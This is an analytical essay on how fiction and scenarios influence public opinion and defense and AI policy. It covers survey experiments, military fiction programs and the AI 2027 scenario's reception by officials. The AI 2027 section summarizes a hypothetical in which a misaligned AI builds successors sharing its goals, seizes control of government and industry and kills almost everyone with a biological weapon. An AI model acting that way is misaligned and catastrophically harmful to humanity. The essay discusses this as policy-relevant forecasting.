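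Carpenter had the better argument about the Martens clause, because public opinion can shift with a favorable scenario and still include a moral objection. She read Horowitz's data as showing that half of his respondents remained strongly opposed even after he told them the weapons were necessary and effective. If so, his scenarios must have moved undecided people more than opponents. But Horowitz's method is more useful for predicting the outcome of a political fight. Their surveys suggest that a practical argument about soldiers' lives can change more answers than a name from science fiction, though the comparison is rough because Carpenter had a representative sample and Horowitz did not.

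Later research has not settled the matter. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) reports that 61 percent of people in 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons in December 2018 and 22 percent supported them. The campaign against these weapons paid for the poll. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national experiment from February 2026, notes the same conflict between surveys, which find opposition, and experiments, which find that opposition depends on the circumstances. It adds that nearly all the earlier experiments used American respondents and that many described the targets as terrorists, which may have made people more willing to approve.

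### "The Hunger Games" and armed rebellion

Carpenter and Young tested a phrase and a list of titles, which are much weaker stimuli than a story. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris gave people actual fiction to test whether dystopian stories, in which an unjust elite rules and the heroes rebel, make political violence seem more acceptable.

In each of three experiments, some participants read a passage from a dystopian novel and watched scenes from the film version. Everyone then rated several actions against an unjust government on a slider from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable"). The first experiment randomly assigned 272 adults recruited online to "The Hunger Games," a similar series called "Divergent," or no story at all. The second, with 406 mostly college-age participants, added a group that watched violent scenes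 from the "Fast and Furious" films, which have no dystopian politics. The third, with 293 participants, added a group that read and watched real news about antigovernment protests in Thailand, including footage of tear gas and bloody injuries.

The table gives the average ratings for the two violent actions, with the dystopian group first.

| Experiment | Comparison | Violent protest | Armed rebellion |
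|---|---|---|---|
| First | "The Hunger Games" and no story | 20 and 12 | 22 and 13 |
| First | "Divergent" and no story | 18 and 12 | 24 and 13 |
| Second | "The Hunger Games" and no story | 31 and 24 | 31 and 22 |
| Third | "The Hunger Games" and no story | 30 and 25 | 29 and 24 |
| Third | "The Hunger Games" and Thai news | 30 and 23 | 29 and 23 |

When Jones and Paris pooled the three experiments, "The Hunger Games" raised the rating for armed rebellion by seven points, for violent protest by six, and for damaging property and cyberattacks by about five each. It had no effect on the rating for civil disobedience, which most people already accepted. The "Fast and Furious" group showed no significant increase in support for violence, so violent images alone don't explain the result.

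These are points on a slider, not percentages of people who changed their minds. Even after "The Hunger Games," the average rating for armed rebellion was only 27 out of 100. Jones and Paris wrote for Good Authority that dystopian fiction is very unlikely to make anyone go into the street and break things. They also found no evidence for the common belief that such stories make people trust politicians less.

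The third experiment is weaker than the other two. The "Hunger Games" group's ratings of the two violent actions did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw nothing. They differed more clearly from those of the group that saw the Thai news, partly because the news group gave slightly lower ratings than the group that saw nothing. Jones and Paris concluded that fiction can be more powerful than news. But the story and the news report also differed in country, familiarity and plot, and a report about Americans might have had more effect than one about Bangkok.

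They also used one-tailed tests, which check only for an increase and so make it easier to call one significant. The pooled results for the two violent actions would pass the usual two-tailed test, but some of the smaller differences might not.

Unlike Young and Carpenter, they found no clear sign that the story had a stronger effect on people who already knew it. Participants who had already read or seen "The Hunger Games" rated violent action about eight points higher, whichever group they were in. This is a correlation, like the one for heavy viewers of science fiction, and it is about as large as the experimental effect. It could mean that the story's influence lasts for years, or that people who tolerate rebellion like stories about it.

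### A robot film and a two-week follow-up

"The Hunger Games" is about rulers and rebels, so any effect on attitudes to technology would be a side effect. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, used a film about a machine that people might someday own. In "Robot and Frank," a retired jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the humanlike robot that looks after him. Watching the whole film took about an hour and a half, far longer than reading a survey question. A control group watched "Safety Not Guaranteed," another science fiction film from 2012, about journalists who interview a man building a time machine.

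The experiment's 56 participants, mostly women and on average 21 years old, answered on five-point scales. Those who had seen the robot film rated their own understanding of what such robots could do a full point higher than the control group did. Their willingness to use one was only 0.16 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. The estimate is so imprecise that the film could have raised willingness by more than half a point or lowered it by a third of a point. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the film made people more willing to use such robots, although it has a reputation for showing this.

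The claim about willingness depends on an indirect effect, which Appel and colleagues calculated by multiplying three estimates. The film raised understanding by 1.00 point. Each extra point of understanding was associated with a rating 0.38 points higher for how well such robots fitted people's sense of themselves, and each extra point on that rating was associated with 0.79 points more willingness. The product, a 0.30-point increase in willingness, was statistically significant.

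Only the first step is experimental. The other two are correlations, because the researchers didn't control whether participants felt that robots suited them. The last correlation is also partly due to the wording of the questions. For the self-image scale, participants were asked whether robots that support old people were "in line with my principles," and for the willingness scale, whether they could imagine using one. Anyone who said yes to the first was likely to say yes to the second. The overall effect was smaller than the indirect one, so something must have worked in the opposite direction. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer picture of the robots may also have put some people off.

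In a follow-up online survey about 16 days later, the participants' gain in understanding had hardly shrunk, from 1.00 point to 0.97. The effect on willingness was still too small to distinguish from zero. The sympathetic film apparently taught students what a care robot is, but it didn't clearly persuade them to want one.

Appel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on learning from stories, in which people used information from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world, but relied on it less than on information from a story with a more ordinary setting. If that holds generally, a realistic thriller should change more beliefs than a story set in deep space.

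### Watching science fiction and supporting AI

Young and Carpenter found that people who watch a lot of science fiction were more opposed to armed robots, but later American surveys have found them more favorable to artificial intelligence, gene editing and robotic space probes.

In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered survey questions about copying a human mind into a computer (mind uploading) and making other planets habitable. They also reported how often they watched science fiction on a four-level scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. After adjustment for age, education, politics and several other differences, each step up in viewing was associated with about a quarter of a point more support for mind uploading on a five-point scale. Viewing frequency had no such direct association with support for making other planets habitable. That support was higher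 among viewers who felt absorbed in the stories, but people who seldom watched science fiction were automatically given an absorption score of zero, so the score partly measures how often people watched.

These results are also correlations, and enthusiasm for technology could easily lead people to science fiction. But if the films do affect attitudes, they can't only be making people afraid. Frequent viewers of science fiction tended to like the idea of mind uploading, even though the television series "Black Mirror" has shown uploaded minds as tortured prisoners as well as reunited lovers.

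News may matter at least as much as fiction. In the same 2024 survey, people who followed news about science and technology were more favorable to both ideas, before the analysis adjusted for other differences. When researchers surveyed the same people about AI more than once, following the news predicted how their attitudes changed between surveys. Asked to comment in their own words, some of those people mentioned science fiction, while others talked about social progress or compared AI to Pandora's box. The comparisons they chose predicted what they thought of AI. Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys show whether the news habit came before the change in opinion, but they can't rule out a third cause, such as a job that exposes a person to both AI and the news.

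None of these experiments gave people a story about AI escaping human control and then asked what governments should do about it. A fair test would need at least three groups: one would read the story, another a plain memo with the same claims and evidence, and the third an unrelated story of the same length. Without the memo, nobody could tell whether readers had responded to the storytelling or to the argument. The researchers would have to ask about particular policies, such as mandatory testing of new models, because people could become more worried about AI in general without wanting a new law. They would also have to ask again some weeks later.

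### From the public to officials

Most of these studies measured ordinary people or students, usually once and soon after they had read or watched something. An official who reads a novel also hears other evidence from staff and objections from rival departments, and may not make a decision until months later. A seven-point shift on a slider might not last once those discussions begin.

Fiction can also influence an official in ways that these experiments would miss. Young and Carpenter's average for 1,000 people would hardly change if the films had transformed one person's views, yet one viewer was enough in the case of "WarGames." After seeing that film, Reagan reportedly asked General Vessey a question. The experiments measured whether people agreed with something, so they could not have detected this kind of agenda effect. To find one, researchers could give policy staff a story or a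 memo and count the questions they then asked a technical expert.

J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave have studied officials more directly. They argue that fiction gives people "synthetic experiences," which the brain treats somewhat like real ones. According to Jones and Paris in Good Authority, Daniel and Musgrave found evidence that Tom Clancy's novels shaped important parts of foreign policy under Reagan and George H. W. Bush. But their research is historical and has no control group of officials who had not read Clancy, so it has the same difficulties as the claims about Le Queux and the Council.

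*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed the weapons more strongly than the general public did, and that active-duty troops, who might have to fight alongside them, opposed them most. If that is right, professional knowledge did not make people more accepting of the weapons. However, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults would normally include fewer than ten people on active duty.

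## Stories ordered by armies and defense ministries

A story ordered by an army comes with a contract, a briefing and known readers, so its influence should be easier to trace than the Council's. The Council's members appointed themselves, worked without pay and could never show that Reagan had read their report. There are good records of the commissions and the stories, but hardly any records of decisions that followed.

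The Council has kept its reputation despite the doubts about it. In 2023 the Big Issue, a British magazine, defended the hiring of novelists, and its most famous example was the claim that Niven and Pournelle "directly lobbied for and influenced" Reagan's decision on SDI.

### From SIGMA to "Ghost Fleet"

Arlan Andrews, an engineer and science fiction writer, founded SIGMA in 1992 so that novelists with technical training could advise US agencies for little more than their expenses. Members including Niven and Pournelle spoke at a Department of Homeland Security conference in 2007. SIGMA mostly gives advice in person, so researchers seldom have a text to compare with later policy.

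In 2005 the Canadian Army hired the novelist Karl Schroeder to write "Crisis in Zefra," in which Canadian peacekeepers fight a street battle in 2025 with swarms of drones and advanced body armor. Schroeder told Liptak, in *How the US military uses sci-fi to imagine the future of war*, that the army wanted a story because its existing scenarios of future war were in "massive, complex reports" that ordinary soldiers and future officers would not read. Liptak credits the story with anticipating the trouble that cellphones cause on a battlefield. Some of that foresight may have come from the army's reports, since Schroeder's task was to make their contents easier to absorb.

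In 2016 the US Marine Corps published "Science Fiction Futures," short stories based on its forecast for 2030 to 2045. The Army Cyber Institute at West Point ordered graphic novels about cyberattacks. Another Army office held a fiction contest that drew more than 150 entries from ten countries, according to Wikipedia.

*Ghost Fleet* (2015), the best-known book in the field, was not an official commission. The novel, by the American defense analysts P. W. Singer and August Cole, is about a war between the United States and China. Singer and Cole coined the term "FICINT" and have run a consulting firm called Useful Fiction since 2020. In the Institute for Future Conflict's *Imagine and Adapt* (2026), Matt Gallagher, writer-in-residence at the US Air Force Academy, recommends *Ghost Fleet* but describes N. K. Jemisin's *Emergency Skin* and Mick Ryan's *White Sun War* as his cadets' favorites.

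Shane Shorter, the senior enlisted leader of US Special Operations Command, gave *Ghost Fleet* more credit. In an interview for *The Fourth Age* (2023), an anthology about special operations, he called the novel a "wake-up call for me and other senior leaders" in the Pacific command. This is good evidence of his own reaction, but he named no decision that changed, and the anthology was edited by Cole and Singer, who wrote the novel. The Obama administration had already announced its shift toward Asia in 2011, four years before the novel appeared.

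In 2023 the British Ministry of Defence announced that it had hired Singer and Cole to write eight short stories about how technology might shape war over the next 20 years. *Useful Fiction*, a list of Singer's publications, includes "Green Wars" and "The Measure of a Mind" from the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

### How the French Red Team worked

France's Red Team is the easiest program to follow from start to finish, because its organizers described their method and government auditors later looked at its cost. In war games and computer security, a red team plays the enemy to find an organization's weak points. The defense innovation agency decided to create this one in the summer of 2019 with the armed forces staff, the weapons procurement directorate and the ministry's strategy directorate, according to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. The agency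 then invited bids to run it, as reported in Theatrum Belli's *Lancement de l'appel public à la concurrence*, and chose Université PSL in Paris.

The ministry set the broad question of what could threaten France and its interests between 2030 and 2060. About ten science fiction writers, screenwriters and illustrators worked on the answers. *La Red Team Défense* (Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas, 2022), written by people who worked for the university and the agency, reports that none of the team had military experience. The writers started from ideas that people had considered unthinkable and worked out the consequences in extreme scenarios.

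Scientists briefed them on technology, politics and society, and they learned how the armed forces work and where they operate. A "Blue Team" of staff from the three military bodies that had helped create the program also gave its views, according to the Ministère des Armées, the French defense ministry. The ministry classified part of the work, so outsiders can judge only the rest.

The university guided the writing, and every scenario had to be plausible. The reason Roussié and colleagues give is that officers who do not believe a scenario argue about whether it could happen and never discuss what they would do. But the rule also gives military advisers some say over what counts as plausible, even though the writers are supposed to challenge those advisers' habits of thought.

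The first scenario, "P-Nation," begins with ecological disasters in the 2030s. Millions of climate refugees take to the sea, where people who have refused government microchips join them. They build floating shantytowns and declare the first nation without territory, which survives by cyberpiracy, attacks on industrial sites and raids for supplies. Other scenarios came with videos and 3D models. In one, a soldier back from a mission describes seeing dead bodies and advertisements for a vacation paradise in the same field of vision.

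The armed forces received several scenarios a year, some of which appeared in three published volumes. The team presented its last two on June 29, 2023, at the Banque de France, and the Ministère des Armées' *Menaces du futur* (2023) lists the heads of weapons procurement and of the innovation agency among the guests. The scenarios were meant to inform thinking about strategy, operations, technology and organization, but none of the official descriptions makes a particular office responsible for responding to them.

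### Soldiers as writers

The US Joint Special Operations University had soldiers write stories instead. In August 2022 it held a two-day workshop in Tampa, Florida, for more than 40 people nominated by their commanders. Singer and Cole taught sessions with titles such as "What Are the Stories We Need to Tell?" Nine participants then wrote seven stories with help from Singer and Cole, who added four of their own. *The Fourth Age* contains all eleven.

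General Bryan Fenton, who led Special Operations Command, gave two purposes for the book in its foreword. He hoped the stories would make people think deeply about the future. "Of equal importance," he wanted to convey the value of special operations forces to senior leaders, elected officials, allies and the public.

### Stories, readers and decisions

Programs like these usually report their outputs, such as stories, readers and courses. An outcome would be a changed requirement, budget or plan.

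| Program | Output | Outcome in an official document |
|---|---|---|
| "Crisis in Zefra" (2005) | One story for soldiers and future officers | None found |
| *Ghost Fleet* (2015) | A novel that military teachers recommend | None found |
| French Red Team (2019–2023) | Eight scenarios and three books | Its method influenced plans for an exercise |
| US special operations workshop (2022) | Eleven stories | None found |
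| British stories (2023) | Eight stories | None found |

France's Red Team had a modest effect on the planning of ORION, a series of large military exercises. In a 2023 review of its work, the Agence de l'innovation de défense, which created the team, reported that early planning for the 2026 exercise drew on the team's "working logic" to put the forces under strain. The planners borrowed a way of working, not a threat from any of the scenarios. The agency also had an interest in showing that its program was useful.

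Shorter made the larger claim that fiction written by members of his command, which they present as war games, influences "our actions and investments." He gave no example, but if he is right, budget documents might show the influence.

"P-Nation" fitted what the ministry was already doing. Roussié and colleagues defend the scenario by pointing to the ministry's later interest in climate change. They cite a new military energy strategy and a study of climate and armed forces, which a research institute wrote for the ministry and published in January 2021. But the energy strategy came out about three months before the Red Team presented "P-Nation" in December 2020, and a month would have been very little time to order and write the study.

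The best independent evidence comes from the Cour des comptes, France's court of auditors, which examined the ministry's foresight work from 2017 to 2024. According to Theatrum Belli's *Fonction anticipation stratégique et prospective des Armées*, a summary of the auditors' report, the Red Team cost €5.83 million. That is about €730,000 for each of its eight scenarios, though the money presumably paid for the classified work too. Its successor, RADAR, cost another €2.61 million. The auditors thought both programs made people more aware of improbable events, but found their impact hard to measure. They wanted some of the money to go to strategic research instead, which the ministry supported with only €2 million in 2024.

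The auditors also noted that the ministry's foresight work as a whole, of which fiction was a small part, had not kept it from being surprised by small armed drones, reusable rockets, the high-intensity war in Ukraine, North Korea's involvement and hostility to France in Africa. This does not count heavily against the Red Team, because its scenarios start in 2030.

### What practitioners say in favor

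Practitioners argue for fiction by pointing out that many ordinary forecasts go unread. Liptak recalls in *Here's a free military science fiction anthology* that Singer has called government white papers "paper Ambien," after the sleeping pill. Shorter thinks stories create an emotional connection that lasts longer than one based on reason alone. This is plausible, and it was the Canadian Army's reason for hiring Schroeder, but it only supports using fiction to spread ideas the army already has.

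The French organizers argue that fiction can also test assumptions. A missile submarine takes more than 20 years to develop and then patrols for about 30, so one conceived in 2022 will have to suit the conflicts of the 2070s. Planners who extrapolate from earlier events, or from their own careers, will probably miss a sharp break with the past. Roussié and colleagues recruited outsiders to widen the range of futures that the ministry considers, though they do not promise to predict such a break. Florence Parly, then the defense minister, asked the writers to show the armed forces paths that "we have not seen or do not want to see."

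Will Slocombe complained in *The Conversation* that militaries take technology ideas from science fiction and ignore its social commentary. Liptak replied in *The role of the military's science fiction* that the opposite is true. The French story about the returning soldier supports Liptak, because it is about what a flood of information does to her mind.

Singer adds that fiction can be valuable for what it prevents. This success is hard to see because an averted disaster never happens, but someone still has to act to avert it. A navy that changed its plans because of a story would have the new plans, and probably a memo explaining them, even if the war never came.

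### Futures that look alike

Anders Engberg-Pedersen, a Danish literature professor, questions whether these stories widen anyone's view. In *Redskab i sikkerhedens tjeneste* (Engberg-Pedersen 2026), published in the newspaper *Weekendavisen* on November 20, he asks why a military should spend time and money on creative writing instead of the art of war. The article's introduction describes the imagined futures as strikingly similar. He had raised a related objection four years earlier, when, according to a blogger's translation in *The war and the future, fictional or not* (2022), he compared *Ghost Fleet* to older literature that became "a form of propaganda" by creating the ultimate image of an enemy.

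The American stories fit his description fairly well. Audacy's *Special Ops command publishes fictional anthology, envisioning the operator of the future* summarizes four plots from *The Fourth Age*, and in two of them American forces attack Chinese facilities. At least three of the eight novels on Gallagher's list are about a war with China. Air University's *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, an article in a US Air Force journal, compares three novels about such a war.

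The French scenarios are more varied. According to the Agence de l'innovation de défense's *Bilan d'activités 2024*, they cover genetics, brain implants, piracy, new states and a private rush into space. But Roussié and colleagues acknowledge that environmental damage appears in all of the team's work. They take this as a sign of the subject's importance. It could also mean that the same small group of writers had the same worries each year.

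Stories that resemble each other may still be right. If China is the most likely opponent in a major war, American officers should think about such a war often, and a story may help them imagine the details. But a story that assumes a war with China cannot test whether planners are right to expect one. Ten such stories may make the war feel more certain, but if their writers all read the same strategy documents, the stories together provide little more evidence than one of them would.

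One reason for the similarity may be that the stories describe futures that suit the clients who order them. In the clearest example, *The Fourth Age*, the client wrote part of the story itself. Ike Wilson, then the university's president, wrote the prologue as fictional Senate testimony set in 2047. In it, a future head of Special Operations Command praises a command video from 2023 that "really got it right" and quotes at length from a real report published by the university. He complains that the country has repeatedly cut its special forces after wars, and he looks forward to telling senators about "the achievements of your latest investment." He admits that the forces have sometimes deserved criticism, but his testimony supports the client's budget.

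The French ministry tried to avoid this by hiring people from outside the military and giving them what the agency called "almost total" freedom, but it still asked them to imagine threats. *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* (Sangar, 2025) discusses the Red Team as an example of how such exercises can militarize a subject. "P-Nation" shows how that could happen by turning people who have lost their homes to the sea into an enemy whose raids force armies to rethink how they fight. A housing or foreign aid ministry might have ordered a very different story about the same flood.

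### Programs still running in 2026

Special Operations Command still works with Singer and Cole. They wrote *Operation LOCK-IN* (Cole and Singer 2026) in support of the command and of SOF Week, an annual convention where companies show equipment to special operations forces. The story follows a near-future team that uses technologies "that will soon be at hand." Singer and Cole supplied the text, and the university's press distributes it with a notice that the views are not the government's. Singer also lists a study of useful fiction for the Canadian military.

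Some of this fiction is written without a commission. The Center for International Maritime Security, a private naval think tank, invites fiction submissions every year, and *Fiction Week 2026* (Filipoff, 2026) announced 12 stories.

In France, RADAR replaced the Red Team in November 2024. At its first event, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Anticipation stratégique* (2024), students, engineers, business leaders and people from the arts worked on a crisis set in 2034. Another of its scenarios concerns a bacterium that destroys plastic. Theatrum Belli's *Ouverture* reports that RADAR had a club of nearly 100 participants by the end of 2025. By then it had also published a book, *Menaces 2035* (2025), and presented its latest results at a defense ministry forum in November. Its activity in 2026 is less clear.

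RADAR still uses writers and illustrators, but they now work with military experts and civilian decision-makers, including people from industry. This makes it more likely that someone who hears a scenario can act on it, but it also brings in more people who already have a view of which threats matter, and some who may have something to sell.

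## AI scenarios and the officials who read them

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027* within about seven weeks of its publication on April 3, 2025, although no army or ministry had ordered it. *AI 2027* is a scenario, a detailed account of one possible future with dates for its events, written to inform decisions rather than to entertain. It describes a race between American and Chinese companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best people at every mental task. In one of its two endings, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

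### From tabletop exercises to a story

The scenario came from a new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and called for more openness from AI companies when he left. The project's *About Us* page describes his three co-authors. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting program run by RAND. Thomas Larsen had founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was a graduate student at Harvard who specialized in AI chips.

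Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. According to the *AI 2027* website, the team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Each exercise lasts four hours and simulates what happens after April 2027, when an American company has built an AI that programs better than any person and China has stolen a copy. Congressional staffers and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part.

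At the end, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and the team credited him with "the fun parts of the story."

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research. In early 2026 its researchers improve their algorithms 50 percent faster than they would without AI. By January 2027 a better model has tripled their pace, and much of their work goes into building an even better one. In February, Chinese spies steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI and let anyone with a copy run it. By the end of the year OpenBrain is close to superintelligence.

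Then the company finds signs that its AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. An employee leaks the warnings to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. If the committee votes to keep racing, the AI designs successors that share its goals, takes over most of the work of government and industry, fills the country with robot factories and finally releases a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down for a few months, the company switches to a safer design, and the American AI turns out to be aligned.

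### Which parts are forecasts

In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that the team chose the answers they considered most likely for the largest questions, about when superhuman AI would arrive, whether it would be misaligned and how the government would respond. They then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they had to give the AI particular goals, and Lifland thinks they put the chance of those goals at 10 or 20 percent. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than half.

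A detailed scenario that describes the most likely event at every step can leave out events that are more likely than not to happen at some point. Lifland's example is a shocking event with a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52 percent. The team therefore included some surprises on purpose, and Lifland thinks they should have included more.

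They also wrote longer studies to support the story. The study of computing power came early, and the story used its numbers directly. The studies of when AI would automate programming, and how fast it would improve after that, came later and mostly explained choices the team had already made, because moving the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. By publication, Kokotajlo's median date had moved from 2027 to 2028, meaning he gave even odds of an earlier or later arrival. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his announcement on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change." Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast case, near the 80th percentile.

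According to a note in the scenario, which Manuel reposted on a discussion forum, the forecast is much better grounded through 2026 than afterward. Until then, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. For 2027 they had to guess how much AI would speed up its own development, and they thought events could plausibly unfold five times faster or slower than in the story. At those speeds, the events of the story's most important year would take either less than three months or five years.

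They wrote the disastrous ending first and still considered it more likely. They added the hopeful one to show what success might involve, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look too certain. They spent some time trying to write a good ending in which the world had plenty of time to make AI safe, but they could not make the politics believable. In the hopeful ending they published, the world has only a few months to make AI safe, and that happens to be enough.

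Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommended reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that grew out of the culture of the AI companies. That seems right, because the dates and the mechanism of self-improvement form an argument that readers can dispute with evidence, while the biological weapon and the leaked memo are there to help them picture one way events might go.

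### What Vance said

Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast in May 2025. Near the start, he asked when Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the "Terminator" films, would be "fully operational" (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Vance came on the podcast later that month. He said, "I'm worried about this stuff," and that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on," though he hadn't listened to the episode.

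Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, short of "the ultimate Skynet scenario." Vance said he didn't know. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vance volunteered in public that he had read the scenario, while he was in office and it was still new. That is far better evidence of a reader in high office than the Council ever had for its 1981 paper, though it is much weaker evidence of how the scenario affected his opinions.

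One critic argued online that people took *AI 2027* as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI. The critic thought Alexander's rewriting had turned it into a techno-thriller driven by the arms race. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings and only the American AI ever turns out well, so a reader could easily conclude that keeping AI safe and beating China are the same thing. The critic wrote that if the scenario was supposed to make Vance take a pause seriously, it had failed completely.

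Another reader replied that getting a vice president to treat a pause as even conceivable was an "immensely positive outcome" for a single piece of writing. American officials had seen new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so Vance did not need a scenario to bring up China. He did not dismiss a pause, which suggested that he understood the danger of losing control of AI.

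The interview supports the critic slightly more, because Vance had already raised the arms race himself, while the pause was Douthat's idea and Vance only declined to reject it. But both readers treated his answer as a result of the scenario, and judging that requires some knowledge of what he thought before. In February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Three months later he was worried. *AI 2027* appeared in between, and he mentioned it himself, so it may well have contributed to the change in tone. But he was also speaking to a different audience. In Paris he was warning other governments against regulation, and in May he was talking to a columnist who had just interviewed Kokotajlo.

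### The date moves later, then earlier

By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which his group defines as AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work, had moved to about 2030. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, celebrated the change in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He was one of the scenario's reviewers before publication, and had then called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science."

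According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was furious and felt that he had been sold "a bill of goods." If so, at least one official besides Vance had taken the date seriously enough to resent the change. (Krishnan left the White House at the end of June 2026. Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reports that he gave no reason.)

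Marcus went much further. He wrote that the country had built its "entire national policy (such as it is)" on the belief that AGI was close, and that popular podcasts had carried the scenario's arguments to Washington. Such a large claim of influence rarely comes from someone who deplores the work, and Marcus had no reason to flatter Kokotajlo. But his evidence is that the scenario's talking points resembled Washington's. He also argued that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic wanted people to think AGI was imminent, to help them raise money. Officials could have got the idea directly from those companies. The administration had also already chosen speed over caution by the time of Vance's Paris speech, two months before the scenario came out.

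The AI Futures Project team complained that people had misread them. Their *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists headlines such as one in *Inc.* about the expert who predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline. The team replied that they had been highly uncertain in April 2025 and still were. The text supports them, but they put a year in the title, and Lifland acknowledges that this led people to focus on dates more than the team expected.

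The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his date for an "automated coder," the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. An update delayed by work on the group's next scenario (AI Futures Project) moved the dates slightly earlier again. The largest change came in the group's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026.

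| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Start of the project | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2027 |
| April 2025 | His median for AGI is 2028 |
| End of 2025 | His median for AGI is about 2030, and for an automated coder late 2029 |
| First quarter of 2026 | His median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Everyone who wrote the update expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown |

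The group now put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Before the November update, even the member who expected such AI soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Marcus had written that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term," which ends in January 2029.

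An official who stopped worrying when the date moved to 2030 would have had to start worrying again within a year. The group's ranges were a better guide than its medians. Even when Lifland's median for an automated coder was 2032, he gave it about a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 25 percent chance of arriving in the late 2030s or later. To be prepared, a government would have had to plan for arrival by the end of 2027 without assuming it would happen.

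### Testing a proposal by writing it out

The AI Futures Project also argues for using scenarios to test policies, which it calls scenario scrutiny. A proposal should still work when someone writes it into a plausible month-by-month scenario in which companies and governments pursue their own interests. Lifland said on AXRP that this makes people work out "what would all the rules actually need to be" and what each party would try to do about them.

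Suppose someone proposes that when a test finds dangerous abilities in a model, the company must stop work on it until a government agency has reviewed it. Writing this as a story reveals a problem that is easy to miss in the one-sentence version. The leading company's model triggers the rule in March, and the review takes six months. A rival three months behind reaches the same point in June, but its own test is less strict, so it keeps going. When the leading company gets permission to continue in September, it is three months behind the rival. To prevent this, the proposal would need a common test for both companies. If the next rival is in China, it would also need an international agreement and a way to check compliance.

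The team had already failed to write a believable good ending with enough time in it. They learned from this that the hard part was getting rival governments to agree to a long delay.

Scenario scrutiny is better at finding problems than at showing that a proposal would work. The people who write a proposal usually also write the scenario that tests it, and they can give the proposal easy opponents without noticing. The French Red Team's scenarios had a similar weakness, since military advisers helped decide what was plausible. Scrutiny would be more convincing if people who disliked a proposal wrote the scenario. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for good alternatives to *AI 2027*, but Lifland was disappointed by how few high-quality ones appeared.

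### Plan A

On July 9, 2026, the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what its six authors think governments should do. In it, the US government acts as they hope it will. *AI 2027* had been a prediction, and the group wrote in a footnote that it did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

They aim to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an international deal in which the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown," and companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly. Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their safety work. Keeping the weights secret would make the models harder to copy. Larsen wants the transition to superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

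The plan would require a great deal from governments that do not trust each other, as its authors know. Kokotajlo told Axios that the group should still recommend what it thought was right, even if its audience would probably ignore it. He later discussed the plan on a podcast from Lawfare, a website about law and national security. The topics included feedback from Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, and why Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

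In September, Trump told the United Nations that he rejected global control of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted stricter limits than Plan A proposes, and in early December he called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Plan A is a compromise between these positions, since it accepts that superintelligence will come but tries to delay it.

### Traces in official documents

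If *AI 2027* influenced a policy document, the document might contain one of the scenario's distinctive terms, such as the "progress multiplier," which measures how much AI speeds up research. Shared talk of a race is very weak evidence of influence. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race." The order Trump signed that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), was aimed mainly at state AI laws, and its statement of purpose begins with "United States leadership." This language fits the scenario, but it fits Vance's Paris speech equally well.

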